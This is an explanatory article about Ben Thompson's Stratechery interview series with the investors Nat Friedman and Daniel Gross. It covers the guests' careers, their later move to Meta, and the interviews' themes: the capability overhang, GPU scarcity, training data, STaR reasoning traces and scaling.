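# Stratechery's AI interviews with Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross

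## Ben Thompson, his two guests and the interview series

Between October 2022 and June 2024, Ben Thompson, who writes the technology-strategy newsletter Stratechery, published seven interviews with the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross about artificial intelligence. The first appeared a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few companies were building products on AI models. By the seventh, Apple had put AI at the center of its annual developer conference, and the three were discussing whether investment in the field had become a bubble. Thompson interviewed the pair at least once more in 2025, the year Meta hired both.

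Friedman and Gross had each worked on AI inside a large company, and both had money in AI startups at the time of the interviews. Their investments, as well as their experience, are relevant to judging what they said.

### Stratechery and its interviews

Thompson publishes essays called Weekly Articles for free and sells the rest of his work by subscription. Subscribers get the Stratechery Update, his analysis of the day's news, as well as the interviews and several podcasts. An older Stratechery subscription page lists a price of $12 a month or $120 a year, while the notes to a later episode of Sharp Tech, a podcast Thompson hosts with Andrew Sharp, list $15 a month or $150 a year.

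Interviews began as an occasional extra. In 2018 Thompson made one of them, Stratechery's *An Interview with Patreon CEO Jack Conte and Memberful CEO Drew Strojny*, free and explained in the introduction why he normally kept interviews behind the paywall. They were partly a benefit for paying subscribers, and he thought the Weekly Articles gave prospective subscribers a more accurate idea of the newsletter. During 2022 he turned the interviews into a separate brand with a weekly schedule. He published 36 that year and 37 in 2023, according to Stratechery's year-in-review posts.

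Thompson publishes each interview as a podcast and a lightly edited transcript, with a short introduction and little else. He wrote in the introduction to Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth About Orion and Reality Labs* (2024) that he had moved over the years towards letting interviews stand without further analysis. Any challenge to a guest therefore has to come during the conversation. Thompson's questions are often long and include his own arguments, so quotations from the transcripts need to name the speaker.

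Because of Stratechery's paywall, non-subscribers can check only part of the series. The free listings give a title and a one-sentence summary, and longer passages reach the public mostly through other people's quotations. For example, *Ben Thompson interview with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman* (2022), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes an exchange from the second interview. Thompson asks whether value will move to the brand around text and images once AI makes text and images commodities. Friedman agrees that trust and real insight will be worth more, and adds that society would benefit if people stopped believing things because they sound formal and authoritative. A transcript of the June 2024 interview also circulates outside the paywall.

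### Friedman and Gross before the series

Friedman comes from open-source software, where he co-founded GNOME, a desktop for the Linux operating system. He was at Microsoft when it bought GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code. While he ran GitHub, from 2018 to 2021, the company built Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. In Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, the payments company's chief executive, Patrick Collison, introduced Friedman as Copilot's architect and said he thought Copilot was the first successful mass-market AI product.

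Friedman told the same audience that antitrust reviews in Europe and Washington kept him from taking charge of GitHub straight after the deal, so he spent a couple of months talking to its users. When he took over, he found a staff with "stage fright", nervous about spoiling a product that people loved, and he pushed them to release more. He judges a product team by how long it takes to have an idea, release it, see how users react and come up with a better idea. For an early product, he likes that to take one day. This thinking fits the complaint he and Thompson shared in the interviews that people had built very little with the models they already had.

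Gross started Greplin, a search engine, in 2010 and later led machine-learning work at Apple. Collison said that Gross "started the AI team" there, and Thompson, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman About Apple and AI* (2024), called him a former head of machine learning. Gross was more specific in that interview, saying he was the "directly responsible individual", Apple's term for the one person who answers for a project, on an annual effort called OS Intelligence that covered machine-learning and AI work across the company. Apple ranked it as a "tent pole", one of its six or seven priorities for the year. Gross worked in the services division but also directed people in the engineering division, because Apple does not tie this kind of responsibility to the org chart.

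Gross also remembered Apple dropping his team's work shortly before a presentation because it was not good enough, so he knew first-hand how Apple picks and discards features. By June 2024 that knowledge was some years old, and when Thompson asked about Apple's recent decisions, Gross said he was guessing.

By 2022 the two were investing together through a firm called NFDG. Collison recalled that they issued a public call for AI products that summer, after noticing that AI research had advanced greatly while almost nobody was working on products. Thompson says they launched a grant program in October. They later bought a supercomputer and offered it to the startups they backed.

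### The interviews

Thompson listed the earlier interviews by month when he introduced the seventh. The second, Stratechery's *An Interview with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman about ChatGPT* (2022), is dated 22 December.

| Date | Title, after "An Interview with" and the guests' names | Main subject, from the title or Stratechery's summary |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | About the Democratization of AI | Decentralized AI, the story of Copilot, the origins of the image generator Stable Diffusion, falling software costs |
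| December 2022 | About ChatGPT and the Near-Term Future of AI | ChatGPT, Apple's opportunity, bias, a "GPU paradox" concerning AI chips |
| March 2023 | About the AI Product Revolution | Products built on AI models |
| August 2023 | About the AI Hype Cycle | Excitement about AI |
| December 2023 | About the Human Component of AI | The part people play in AI |
| February 2024 | Reasoning About AI | Reasoning and AI |
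| June 2024 | About Apple and AI | Apple, OpenAI, whether AI was in a bubble, what would come next |

The series continued after June 2024. Stratechery's review of 2025 (Stratechery, 2025) lists "Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman on AI" among that year's interviews with analysts, which brings the total to at least eight. The interview probably took place in early 2025, since it is listed between Jon Yu on YouTube and semiconductors and Matthew Ball on gaming, both of whom Thompson interviewed around the start of the year.

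Stratechery's archive is an incomplete record of the series. One listing in Stratechery's *Interviews* goes directly from Yu to Ball, omitting the 2025 conversation. The site's topic page on the pair, *Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross*, shows only the interviews of October 2022, December 2022 and June 2024. An interview's absence from these pages is therefore weak evidence that it didn't take place. On 5 December 2026, the sidebar of Thompson's *AI* page listed the site's three newest interviews, which were with the head of Amazon's cloud business, the chief executive of Roblox and the analyst Eric Seufert. Friedman and Gross could still have returned earlier in 2026.

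### Why Thompson made an exception for investors

Thompson mostly avoids interviewing venture capitalists. In Stratechery's 2023 *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, he told Andreessen, one of the best known of them, that investors find it hard not to "talk one's book", or promote what they own. He allowed that founders do the same, but said a founder is fully committed to one company and has no choice. Andreessen teased him that by this standard all his other guests must be pure as snow. Thompson conceded that he had softened his policy when it came to AI because of Friedman and Gross. He joked that they were so committed to the role of venture capitalist that they had bought a supercomputer for their startups, and said his policy was "fading very quickly".

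This is a weak justification, because an investor who also owns a supercomputer has more financial interests to promote. Thompson came closer to a real argument later in the same conversation, though he was talking about the press in general. He said that people who understand technology well enough to argue for it will probably work at a technology company, where they earn more than they would as journalists. If that is right, an interviewer who wants informed guests will often have to accept people with a financial stake in the subject.

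In his introduction to the June 2024 interview, Thompson explains the exception differently. He wrote that the series began because he and the two investors felt there was not nearly enough activity or discussion around AI. ChatGPT arrived a month later, Friedman and Gross became two of the leading investors in the field, and Thompson kept going because he found the series valuable and his readers liked it.

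In the same introduction, Thompson warned readers that the guests might hold stakes in some of the companies under discussion. He did not name the companies, so subscribers could not tell from the warning which remarks concerned the guests' own investments. In 2025, Huang and Weinberg reported in *Meta in Talks to Hire AI Investors Friedman and Gross*, an article for the technology news site The Information, that NFDG held stakes in top AI startups and was worth billions of dollars on paper.

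Some of the guests' opinions suited people in their position. Friedman said in June 2024 that the companies making the leading models would have no pricing power, and he called this great news for anyone building applications. He and Gross had been urging founders to build AI products since 2022. The forecast could still be correct, but checking it requires evidence from outside the interview.

### From investing to Meta

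In 2024, the year of the sixth and seventh interviews, Gross also started another company, the AI firm Safe Superintelligence, with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. Gross served as its chief executive. In his introduction of 13 June, Thompson presents both guests as investors and does not mention the company.

A year later Meta was building a new AI organization, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data-labeling firm Scale AI. Huang and Weinberg reported that Meta was in advanced talks to hire Friedman and Gross and to buy out part of their fund. Thompson discussed the news on his podcast, Sharp Tech. The episode notes call the two "frequent Stratechery guests" and put the possible offer above $1 billion.

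Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, confirmed Friedman's arrival in a memo that Fortune (2025) obtained at the end of June. Friedman would lead the lab with Wang and take charge of AI products and applied research. Meta also hired Gross, as The Decoder reported. Sutskever took over as chief executive of Safe Superintelligence and, according to CTech, intended to keep the company independent.

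Both men's jobs then changed somewhat. In an August reorganization Meta divided the lab's work into four groups, and Fortune (2025) reported that Friedman was running products and applied research and reporting to Wang. Mann and Huang's January 2026 org chart in *Meta Superintelligence Labs* still lists Friedman as the lab's co-leader. Gross moved towards infrastructure. Also in January, Zuckerberg announced Meta Compute, an initiative to build hundreds of gigawatts of AI computing capacity over time, and The Information listed Gross as one of the initiative's two heads, reporting directly to Zuckerberg.

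At Stripe's conference on 30 April 2026, Gross said that he and Friedman both still worked at Meta and that he was responsible for its compute strategy. He spoke of the venture firm as something they "used to run", although Stripe billed each of them as "Investor and Entrepreneur". This is the latest clear confirmation of their jobs, and their positions in December 2026 remain unconfirmed.

Their move to Meta changes how much weight readers can give their statements. In the June 2024 interview, Friedman, then an outside investor, counted Meta among the companies competing to build the best models. Since the summer of 2025, he and Gross have spoken about AI as Meta executives.

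### Terms the conversations take for granted

Thompson and his guests talk as people who know how companies make AI models. A model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers adjust them through training until the model's output is useful. Pre-training is the first, large training run on general data, in which a language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. Post-training then shapes the model's behavior and skills, such as following instructions. Scaling means improving models by training them with more computing power, data and parameters.

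Inference is running a trained model to answer requests. A developer pays for training before a model's release but pays for inference every time somebody uses it, so a popular product stays expensive. Gross said in June 2024 that companies usually launch a model that is expensive to run, then cut the cost by training a smaller model to imitate it (distillation) or by storing its numbers less precisely (quantization).

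Anyone can download and run the trained weights of an open model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access, often through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Stable Diffusion, whose origins Thompson discussed with his guests in the first interview, was an open model, so programmers could build on it without asking its makers for permission.

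## October 2022: few AI products and newly open models

When Friedman left GitHub in 2021, he expected many new AI products. Copilot had shown what a language model could do inside a programmer's editor, and he assumed other people would soon experiment with the same models. A year later he had seen surprisingly little of this, and he explained why in the first interview with Thompson. Stratechery's *The Accidental Consumer Tech Company*, a free post from March 2023, quotes two paragraphs of his answer.

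### The capability overhang

Friedman said that researchers had "raced ahead" and were producing new capabilities every day, while entrepreneurs and product designers had only begun to ask what people might want that nobody could have built before. He called the gap between what existing AI models could do and what products did with them a capability overhang. If he was right, people could already build valuable products with the models available.

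Friedman partly blamed OpenAI's example for the small number of AI products. He placed OpenAI somewhere between a startup and a research lab, and thought a generation of AI startups had copied its style. People at these startups gained status from publications and citations, which gave them less reason to look for customers. He also expected more products to benefit research by showing whether researchers' claims held up in use.

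He and Gross had already built their grant program, AI Grant, around this view. Their list of product ideas from August 2022 includes versions of Copilot for customer support, law and sales, and they found it odd that more people weren't trying these. They also advised founders to design products so that a model's mistakes do the user little harm.

That advice matches what Friedman had learned at GitHub. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his team's first prototype, in 2020, was a chatbot for programming questions. It was excellent in demonstrations, but only about a quarter of its answers were good. The team then tried generating whole functions and offering several versions of each. Programmers had to request the code, wait for it and read every version, and often none worked. The design that succeeded showed a suggestion in gray text at the cursor, usually a single line,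 which a programmer could ignore. The team spent four or five months finding this design and a model small enough to respond quickly but large enough to be accurate. More than 60% of the early users, who were GitHub engineers, were still using Copilot 30 days after installing it.

Copilot therefore supports only part of Friedman's argument. Better design turned an unreliable model into a popular product, but the chatbot failed because the model wasn't good enough, and GitHub's product work didn't fix that in 2020.

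ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about a month after the interview, is similarly mixed evidence. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, from March 2025, Altman recalled that OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but launched ChatGPT with the weaker GPT-3.5. Most of his colleagues expected little interest, though they had noticed that developers enjoyed chatting with the model on a page meant for testing it. A model that OpenAI's staff already considered outdated thus amazed the public, as one would expect if there was an overhang.

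Altman's other recollections count against Friedman's explanation that too few people were working on products. OpenAI had thought about a chatbot before it sold access to GPT-3, but held off because it considered the models too weak. It later improved them with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a kind of post-training that uses people's judgments of a model's answers. Developers could build on GPT-3 from 2020, yet Altman said copywriting was the only category in which they built a real business. Friedman's explanation doesn't account for the developers who tried and found the model inadequate. It also doesn't explain why the breakthrough product came from OpenAI, the lab whose culture he thought startups should stop copying.

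By June 2024 the claim had changed somewhat. In a Stratechery interview that month, Thompson told Friedman and Gross that "no one's building products" almost seemed to be still true. Friedman agreed, saying he saw a "massive capability overhang" and was shocked by how little had happened. But Thompson immediately added that people were certainly building products, and that the product nobody could have imagined was still missing. He compared AI with the internet, which he said took about 15 years to produce the personalized feed. Gross was still looking for a new interface good enough to make people abandon their default apps. Friedman knew of dozens of startups making more than $50 million, though not as many as a hundred.

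This is a much higher standard than the one Friedman set in 2022, and a shortage of unimaginable products is hard to disprove at any date. Observers could check whether there was a shortage of people building AI products, and that shortage was ending by March 2023, when Thompson wrote that there was no longer a shortage of people paying attention to products.

### Copilot as a test of reasoning

Friedman kept hearing that AI would "solve reasoning over time", and he proposed a way to check. If models were learning to reason, a tool like Copilot would eventually write close to 100% of a programmer's code. The test is appealing because programmers find out fairly quickly whether code works and have little reason to keep using a tool that wastes their time.

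In March 2025 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, estimated that AI was probably writing more than half of the code at many companies. He expected more from coding agents, which carry out programming tasks on their own, but told Stratechery that nobody was doing this "for real yet". Thompson asked whether the obstacle was the product or the model. Altman said it was the model, so he did not think an overhang was the problem for this next stage of the Copilot test.

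Thompson wrote in Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five* (2025) that startups such as Cursor, an AI code editor, and the model developers' own tools had overtaken Copilot. Cursor was among the first group of companies AI Grant funded.

The highest figure comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) reports that the company said Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions that month. This is close to Friedman's threshold, but there are several reasons not to treat it as a full answer to his question.

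The figure covers Anthropic's use of its own product, by engineers who know it unusually well, while Friedman was asking about programmers in general. The share also depends on how much code a company produces. Anthropic put the daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level. At that volume, code written by hand at the 2024 rate would make up only about 2% of the total. A 90% share can therefore come from additional code as well as from AI taking over work that people used to do. Infobae also reported that the engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work, so they still do some of the reasoning about what to build and whether the result is right.

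Friedman has since given a reason to read the Copilot test more narrowly. At Stripe's conference in April 2026, he said that AI developers had covered coding well, while other fields still lacked suitable training tasks and data. He thought software was relatively easy to cover, partly because the people making AI already know how to program. If he is right, a model could pass the Copilot test and still reason poorly about, say, a company's finances.

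### Stable Diffusion and decentralized AI

The other half of the October interview concerned who would control AI. Little about this discussion is public. Stratechery's one-sentence summary lists the topics, including why software would become "truly deflationary", but not the arguments. Other accounts from the period and Friedman's later remarks give a reasonable idea of the case for decentralization, but not of how he and Gross made it in the interview.

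Stable Diffusion's developers released it as an open model in August 2022, two months before the interview. Latent Space's *How Open Source is eating AI*, written that year, argues that well-funded research teams were very good at producing new models, while the open-source community was better at finding uses for them and making them practical. One example is Dreambooth, a method for teaching an image model to depict a particular person or object. This argument is close to Friedman's complaint about products. Releasing a model lets outsiders look for uses if research labs don't employ enough people to do so.

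By December 2022, Friedman had a good example, and he told Thompson about it. Riffusion uses Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of sound, which software then turns into music. Thompson credited him with the example in a January 2023 essay, which the market commentator Eoin Treacy (2023) excerpted in *AI and the Big Five*. Thompson took Riffusion as a sign that cheap images might have uses nobody could yet predict.

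Some supporters of open models were more concerned about power. In an interview on the swyx backup pod, a speaker, evidently Emad Mostaque, founder of Stable Diffusion's developer Stability AI, said that it would be bad business and ethically wrong for any one company to control such models. In 2023, Friedman reasoned more like a hobbyist. He told Patel how excited he was to run LLaMA, Meta's language model, on his laptop after a programmer had compressed it, and he judged it almost as good as GPT-3. He argued that people can try more things when they have more access. He was increasingly worried about accidents and misuse in the long term, but on balance he still preferred that more people could experiment with the models of the day.

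Thompson also came to see open source as a major force. In a later article on Google's AI plans, he expected the real contest to be between established companies and open source. Stratechery's *Open Source* topic page lists that article with the October interview, but this doesn't show that he got the view from his guests.

In late 2026 open models are in wide commercial use, and the best of them are some months behind the best closed models. Most of the strongest come from China. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) covered a congressional report that named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor among the American companies using Chinese models. According to the report, companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. Amazon has tried to offer an American alternative, Ergo. *Amazon's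 Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reported that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%.

This decentralization differs from the kind that excited Friedman in 2023. The French company Mistral released an open model with a trillion parameters in October 2026. Even at four bits per parameter, the compression used for Friedman's copy of LLaMA, it would take up about 500 gigabytes, far too much for an ordinary laptop. Businesses can now choose among suppliers and run a model on their own terms, but only a few large organizations still train leading models. Those organizations can also fall behind. In Stratechery's 2025 review, Thompson called Meta's Llama 4 disappointing and said it led to the recruiting campaign that brought in Friedman and Gross.

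### Cheaper software and cheaper text

Software would be deflationary if AI made it cheaper to write and competition then forced sellers to lower their prices. Gross made a fuller version of the argument at Stripe's conference in 2026. He thought that with the cost of producing software "collapsing", large companies could let their teams duplicate one another's work instead of spending time coordinating. He also expected the economics of subscription software to change, because those businesses had depended on software being expensive to make. Friedman described buying a second-hand skin scanner that wouldn't run without a missing security key, and having Anthropic's coding agent write new software for it for about $100.

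It is less certain whether prices will fall across the economy. Gross compared AI to China's entry into world trade, which let consumers buy more for less, but he did not claim to know even the direction of the overall effect. He also described a new expense, the large bills that individual employees could now run up for AI agents. By January 2026, the pressure on software companies was familiar enough that Thompson, in *An Interview with Ben Thompson by John Collison*, discussed whether software was dead.

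Thompson and Friedman had applied similar reasoning to writing in their December 2022 exchange on trust and brands. Friedman compared polished prose to a suit, which no longer shows that the wearer is reliable once everybody can afford one. Similarly, four paragraphs of complete sentences no longer show that the writer has an original idea. When Friedman spoke of the rising value of insight, Thompson interrupted to suggest that surprising ideas might succeed whether or not they were true, according to the excerpt on Marginal Revolution. Friedman's answer depended on readers becoming more skeptical, which he presented as a possibility, not a forecast.

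He was also measured about ChatGPT, then a few weeks old. He hadn't seen it produce an insight that changed how he understood the world. He found it useful for brainstorming because it would list five obvious ideas, and sometimes he hadn't tried two of them. Later models have gone well beyond this.

### ChatGPT and the Aggregator thesis

The first interview's clearest documented influence on Thompson's own work is in a March 2023 post that quotes Friedman. ChatGPT had gained over 100 million users within weeks, and OpenAI had just announced plugins, which let ChatGPT use services such as Expedia and Instacart. Thompson argued that OpenAI had become a consumer technology company by accident, and he used Friedman's remarks to show that its culture had not prepared it for this.

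Friedman had made a narrower point, describing OpenAI as partly a research lab and criticizing the startups that imitated it. In the passage Thompson quotes, he does not discuss what OpenAI should sell or how it should treat developers.

Thompson added his own theory of Aggregators, which are companies that attract customers with a product they choose freely. The large customer base then attracts suppliers, which gives the Aggregator power over those suppliers. ChatGPT had the customers, and plugins were beginning to bring in suppliers. Thompson imagined OpenAI auctioning the default position in a category such as travel.

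He concluded from this that OpenAI's API was a distraction. The company had once expected the API to be its main business, but serving outside developers used scarce chips that ChatGPT needed and required OpenAI to keep old versions working. Thompson thought that, on a "cold-blooded" business analysis, OpenAI should give up the API. He doubted it would do so for the time being, and advised startups to consider getting the models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service instead. The API's survival therefore bears on the quality of his advice, but doesn't show that he predicted wrongly.

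Thompson put the thesis to Altman in the 2025 interview with Stratechery. Altman confirmed that OpenAI had planned to publish research papers, with no product or business model in mind, and said he had not thought he was signing up to run a large consumer internet company. He also accepted an important part of the Aggregator argument when he said that a site with a billion daily users would be worth more in five years than the most advanced model.

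Altman and Thompson disagreed about the API. Altman wanted a few very large products, plus an OpenAI account that would let people sign in to other companies' services and use their customized model there. Thompson answered that it is hard to be both a platform and an Aggregator. He thought Facebook did better once smartphones forced it to drop its platform ambitions and concentrate on advertising. Altman was wary of advertising and did not think OpenAI could succeed by doing just one thing.

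OpenAI has continued to invest in selling to developers and businesses. In March 2025 it introduced a new API and promised to maintain the older one, which Thompson said had become an industry standard. A few months later, in his Stratechery review of the large technology companies, Thompson still called OpenAI the accidental consumer tech company and judged that ChatGPT had won the consumer market. But he urged Microsoft to secure permanent rights to sell OpenAI's API through Azure, even if it had to give up many of its rights to the rest of OpenAI's business. That advice is hard to reconcile with the view that the API was a waste of OpenAI's resources.

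By April 2026, Thompson was analyzing an internal OpenAI memo about competing with Anthropic for business customers (Stratechery, 2026). The memo's subject does not show how much the API earns, and OpenAI might have improved ChatGPT faster without the API. But abandoning the API in 2023 would have weakened OpenAI's position in a market it later considered worth competing in.

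## What the guests thought could limit AI progress

By June 2024, Friedman saw a debate over what was holding AI back. Some researchers wanted more scale, mainly more computing power. Others thought the field needed better algorithms, and therefore more good researchers. A third group thought models were hitting a "data wall", a shortage of high-quality material to learn from. Friedman believed the capability overhang was still the main obstacle to progress that users could feel. But he and Gross had invested in computing power, and they kept returning to data in the interviews.

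### Scarce chips and the Andromeda Cluster

Stratechery's free summary of the December 2022 interview lists a "GPU paradox" without explaining it. GPUs are the chips developers use to train and run AI models, and startups found them very hard to rent during the next year.

a16z's *How GPU Access Helps Startups Be Agile*, from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, says that the market rate for short-term GPU capacity rose three- to fourfold between late 2020 and mid-2023. Cloud companies favored customers who signed long contracts. To get the hourly price that had recently come with a six-month contract, a startup had to commit to three years, which could cost more than it had raised. Andreessen Horowitz also attracted founders by offering them GPUs, so it had an interest in describing the shortage as severe. But large companies were short of chips too, and Microsoft was rationing them internally.

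Friedman and Gross announced their answer, the Andromeda Cluster, in June 2023. According to Business Insider's *Nvidia GPUs are so hard to get* (2023), it had 2,512 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs and could train a model with 65 billion parameters in about 10 days. This is plausible. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. Meta trained the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives:

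6 × (65 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ operations

Finishing in 10 days would require each of Andromeda's chips to perform about 250 trillion operations per second, roughly a quarter of an H100's theoretical maximum at the 16-bit precision developers often use for training.

Only startups backed by the two investors could use the cluster. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*, investor-run clusters, including Andromeda, generally let a startup rent 512 or 1,000 GPUs for a short period at well below the usual price in exchange for equity. This suited young companies, which needed many chips during a training run and far fewer afterwards.

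It is less clear who owned the hardware. Business Insider reported that the investors had bought the GPUs. The cluster's website listed the chips' total weight, 3,291 kilograms, which a Hacker News commenter took as a sign that the investors owned them, while others guessed that they were leasing. Upstarts Media's *The $1.5B Compute Startup Helping AI's Hottest Companies Find GPUs* later reported that Andromeda leased its capacity from CoreWeave and other providers. If so, Thompson spoke loosely when he said his guests had bought a supercomputer. Upstarts Media also cites a Forbes report that the investors committed more than $100 million upfront, and says they had over 4,000 GPUs by early 2024.

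Andromeda soon sold out, and its staff started phoning telecom companies, cryptocurrency miners and hardware makers to find more chips. Wil Moushey, whom Gross recruited in November 2023 to run the project, told Upstarts Media that the common belief that no capacity existed "was actually wrong". Moushey has a commercial interest in saying this, because his business matches buyers with spare chips. Still, his staff did find chips, which suggests that some of the shortage came from rigid contracts and the difficulty of finding and testing hardware. *AI Investors Hoard GPU Power*, a 2024 article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that the shortage had eased significantly, though startups still struggled to get enough capacity to train large models.

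Andromeda is now a separate company, which investors valued at $1.5 billion in early 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it offers capacity from more than 100 providers. Andromeda's *A view from billions of GPU-Hours* calls compute the primary constraint on AI progress, ahead of models and talent, a claim that also helps the company sell its service. Demand for that service has grown, and Andromeda now manages tens of thousands of GPUs at a time, according to Upstarts Media, up from just over 4,000 in early 2024. In April 2026, Friedman advised the audience at Stripe's conference to buy next year's computer immediately because he expected prices to rise.

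### Friedman's browser experiment and the case for better data

Friedman learned how much training data matters from natbot, a program he wrote that used GPT-3 to browse the web. Natbot gave the model a goal and a simplified text version of a web page, and the model replied with a command, such as clicking a link or typing into a field. It "kind of worked", he told Stratechery in June 2024. When he got early access to GPT-4, which was evidently a much better model, he switched natbot to it and expected a large improvement, but natbot improved only a little. Friedman concluded that the training data lacked examples of browsing and taking actions.

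He gave no success rates, and other explanations are possible. For example, he had designed natbot for GPT-3, and the simplified pages may have left out information that a stronger model could have used. But OpenAI later acted on the same diagnosis when it trained the model behind Operator, a browsing agent it released in January 2025, specifically to use on-screen buttons, menus and text fields.

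If a model needs good examples of each skill, people have to produce them. Friedman thought the AI industry slightly overrated the data companies collect from their users. He believed OpenAI would do very well even without ChatGPT's user data, because it was willing to spend a billion dollars a year on high-quality labeled data. Producing such data takes thousands of workers and, in his words, "extreme attention to detail".

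Gross doubted that a large private store of data protects a company from competitors. He said each additional example affects a language model so widely that a developer can get quite far with a small amount of very good data. He called knowing what to collect "more of an art than a science" and compared the work to the way Apple's designers labor over pixels. He thought some labs had struggled compared with Mistral partly because they had a "scale culture", which he thought was often at odds with Mistral's culture of "sweating details".

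This is an impression of how companies work, and outsiders can't easily test it. Mistral's first model, from September 2023, had 7 billion parameters and beat a Meta model almost twice its size in Mistral's own tests. But Mistral didn't disclose its training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the advantage came from careful data selection. Mistral has since pursued scale too, with a trillion-parameter model in October 2026. Gross's argument is probably strongest for post-training, because by then a model has already learned from a huge amount of text.

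Friedman's later experience at Meta supports the point about organization. He told Stripe's audience that the company's tool for collecting labels was cumbersome and required many approvals. So even though money wasn't the obstacle, staff bundled all kinds of tasks into one, collected labels less often, and learned less from the results. In 2026, he still thought that when a model lacked a capability, "it's usually data".

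### Text as the end of thinking

Gross argued that a model trained on web pages is exposed to only "the final layer of human cognition", a point Friedman recalled him making in their first conversation together. A published proof, for example, usually omits the guesses, checks and abandoned attempts that came before it. Such text gives a model many answers but relatively few examples of how people found them, so collecting more of it would not by itself solve the problem.

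The web contains some of this material, such as worked exercises and forum threads in which programmers try one fix after another, so Gross's claim is about the amount. In June 2024 Friedman described two ways to get more. A lab could pay people such as lawyers to write down the reasoning behind their conclusions. It could also have a model generate reasoning traces, which costs less but requires a way to separate good traces from bad ones. He cited work by Eric Zelikman, whose STaR method does this by checking answers.

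### How STaR works

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with a language model, a few worked examples and a set of questions with known answers. The model wrote a reasoning trace and an answer for each question. The researchers then fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on the small set of traces that reached the correct answer, and had the improved model try again.

Suppose a shop has 23 apples, sells 9 and receives 12 more. The correct total is 26, and a model might produce these traces:

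| Reasoning trace | Answer | Kept for training? |
|---|---|---|
| 23 − 9 = 14, then 14 + 12 = 26 | 26 | Yes |
| 23 + 9 = 32, then 32 + 12 = 44 | 44 | No |
| 23 − 9 = 16, then 16 + 12 = 26 | 26 | Yes |

The last trace contains two mistakes that cancel out. STaR keeps it anyway, because it checks only the answer.

Training on the good trace makes the model more likely to subtract sold items in similar problems. In the next round it may solve problems it previously got wrong, and those traces give it more to learn from. For problems the model still got wrong, the researchers supplied the correct answer as a hint and asked for a trace leading to it. They then removed the hint and added the trace to the training set.

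The researchers tested STaR on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, scored 72.5% after STaR, compared with 60.0% after training on the answers alone. A version of GPT-3 about 30 times as large scored 73.0% after training on the answers alone. Each question had five choices, so a trace that ended in a random guess had a one-in-five chance of passing the filter.

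### What the reasoning models confirmed

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, three months after Friedman described STaR to Thompson. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and published how it had trained the model. Both models write long reasoning traces before they answer, and were much better at mathematics and programming than earlier models. The guests were right that developers could gain a lot by training models on reasoning steps as well as answers.

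The newer models from OpenAI and DeepSeek learn from these traces differently, through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and training makes successful behavior more likely. DeepSeek had its model write a group of responses to each problem and scored them automatically, for example by checking the final answer or running the code. Training then encouraged responses that scored above the group's average and discouraged those below it. In the apple example, the three traces would score 1, 0 and 1, averaging about 0.67, so the flawed third trace would still be rewarded. Training would push the model away from the second trace, whereas STaR would just discard it.

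DeepSeek also trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, without first showing it example reasoning traces. Its score on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. So developers don't always need experts to write out the missing steps, at least when a computer can check the answer and the model has already learned enough in pre-training to succeed occasionally.

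R1-Zero's reasoning traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. This bears on Thompson's June 2024 question of whether imitating human reasoning was a trap. Gross thought it might be, and said that people hadn't achieved flight by copying nature. Developers still have to decide what counts as success. In April 2026 Stripe's president, John Collison, asked why AI was still unreliable with company finances. Gross answered that verification quickly becomes a bottleneck. Collison objected that finance is "a very closed loop task", and Friedman agreed that a lab could build suitable training tasks for it, but thought they were hard to make.

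### Three reasons the scaling curve might bend

Reasoning traces gave developers a new way to improve a model after pre-training. They did not settle whether larger pre-training runs would keep paying off. Friedman described this question to Stratechery in terms of a "log-log graph", on which AI developers hope to keep drawing a straight line. Researchers have found that a language model's prediction error falls roughly as a power of the computing power used in training:

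error ≈ a × C⁻ᵇ

Here C is computing power, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Taking logarithms gives log(error) ≈ log(a) − b × log(C), which is a straight line. If b is 0.05, ten times as much computing power reduces the error by about 11%, and a further 11% reduction requires another tenfold increase. Scaling is therefore expensive even while the line stays straight. If the line flattens, developers get a smaller reduction in error for the same money.

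Friedman gave three reasons why AI progress might slow. Models might gain less intelligence from additional data. Developers might run short of data that differs from what their models have already seen, so the models would learn little from each new token. Or the two or three leading companies might each make mistakes in their training runs.

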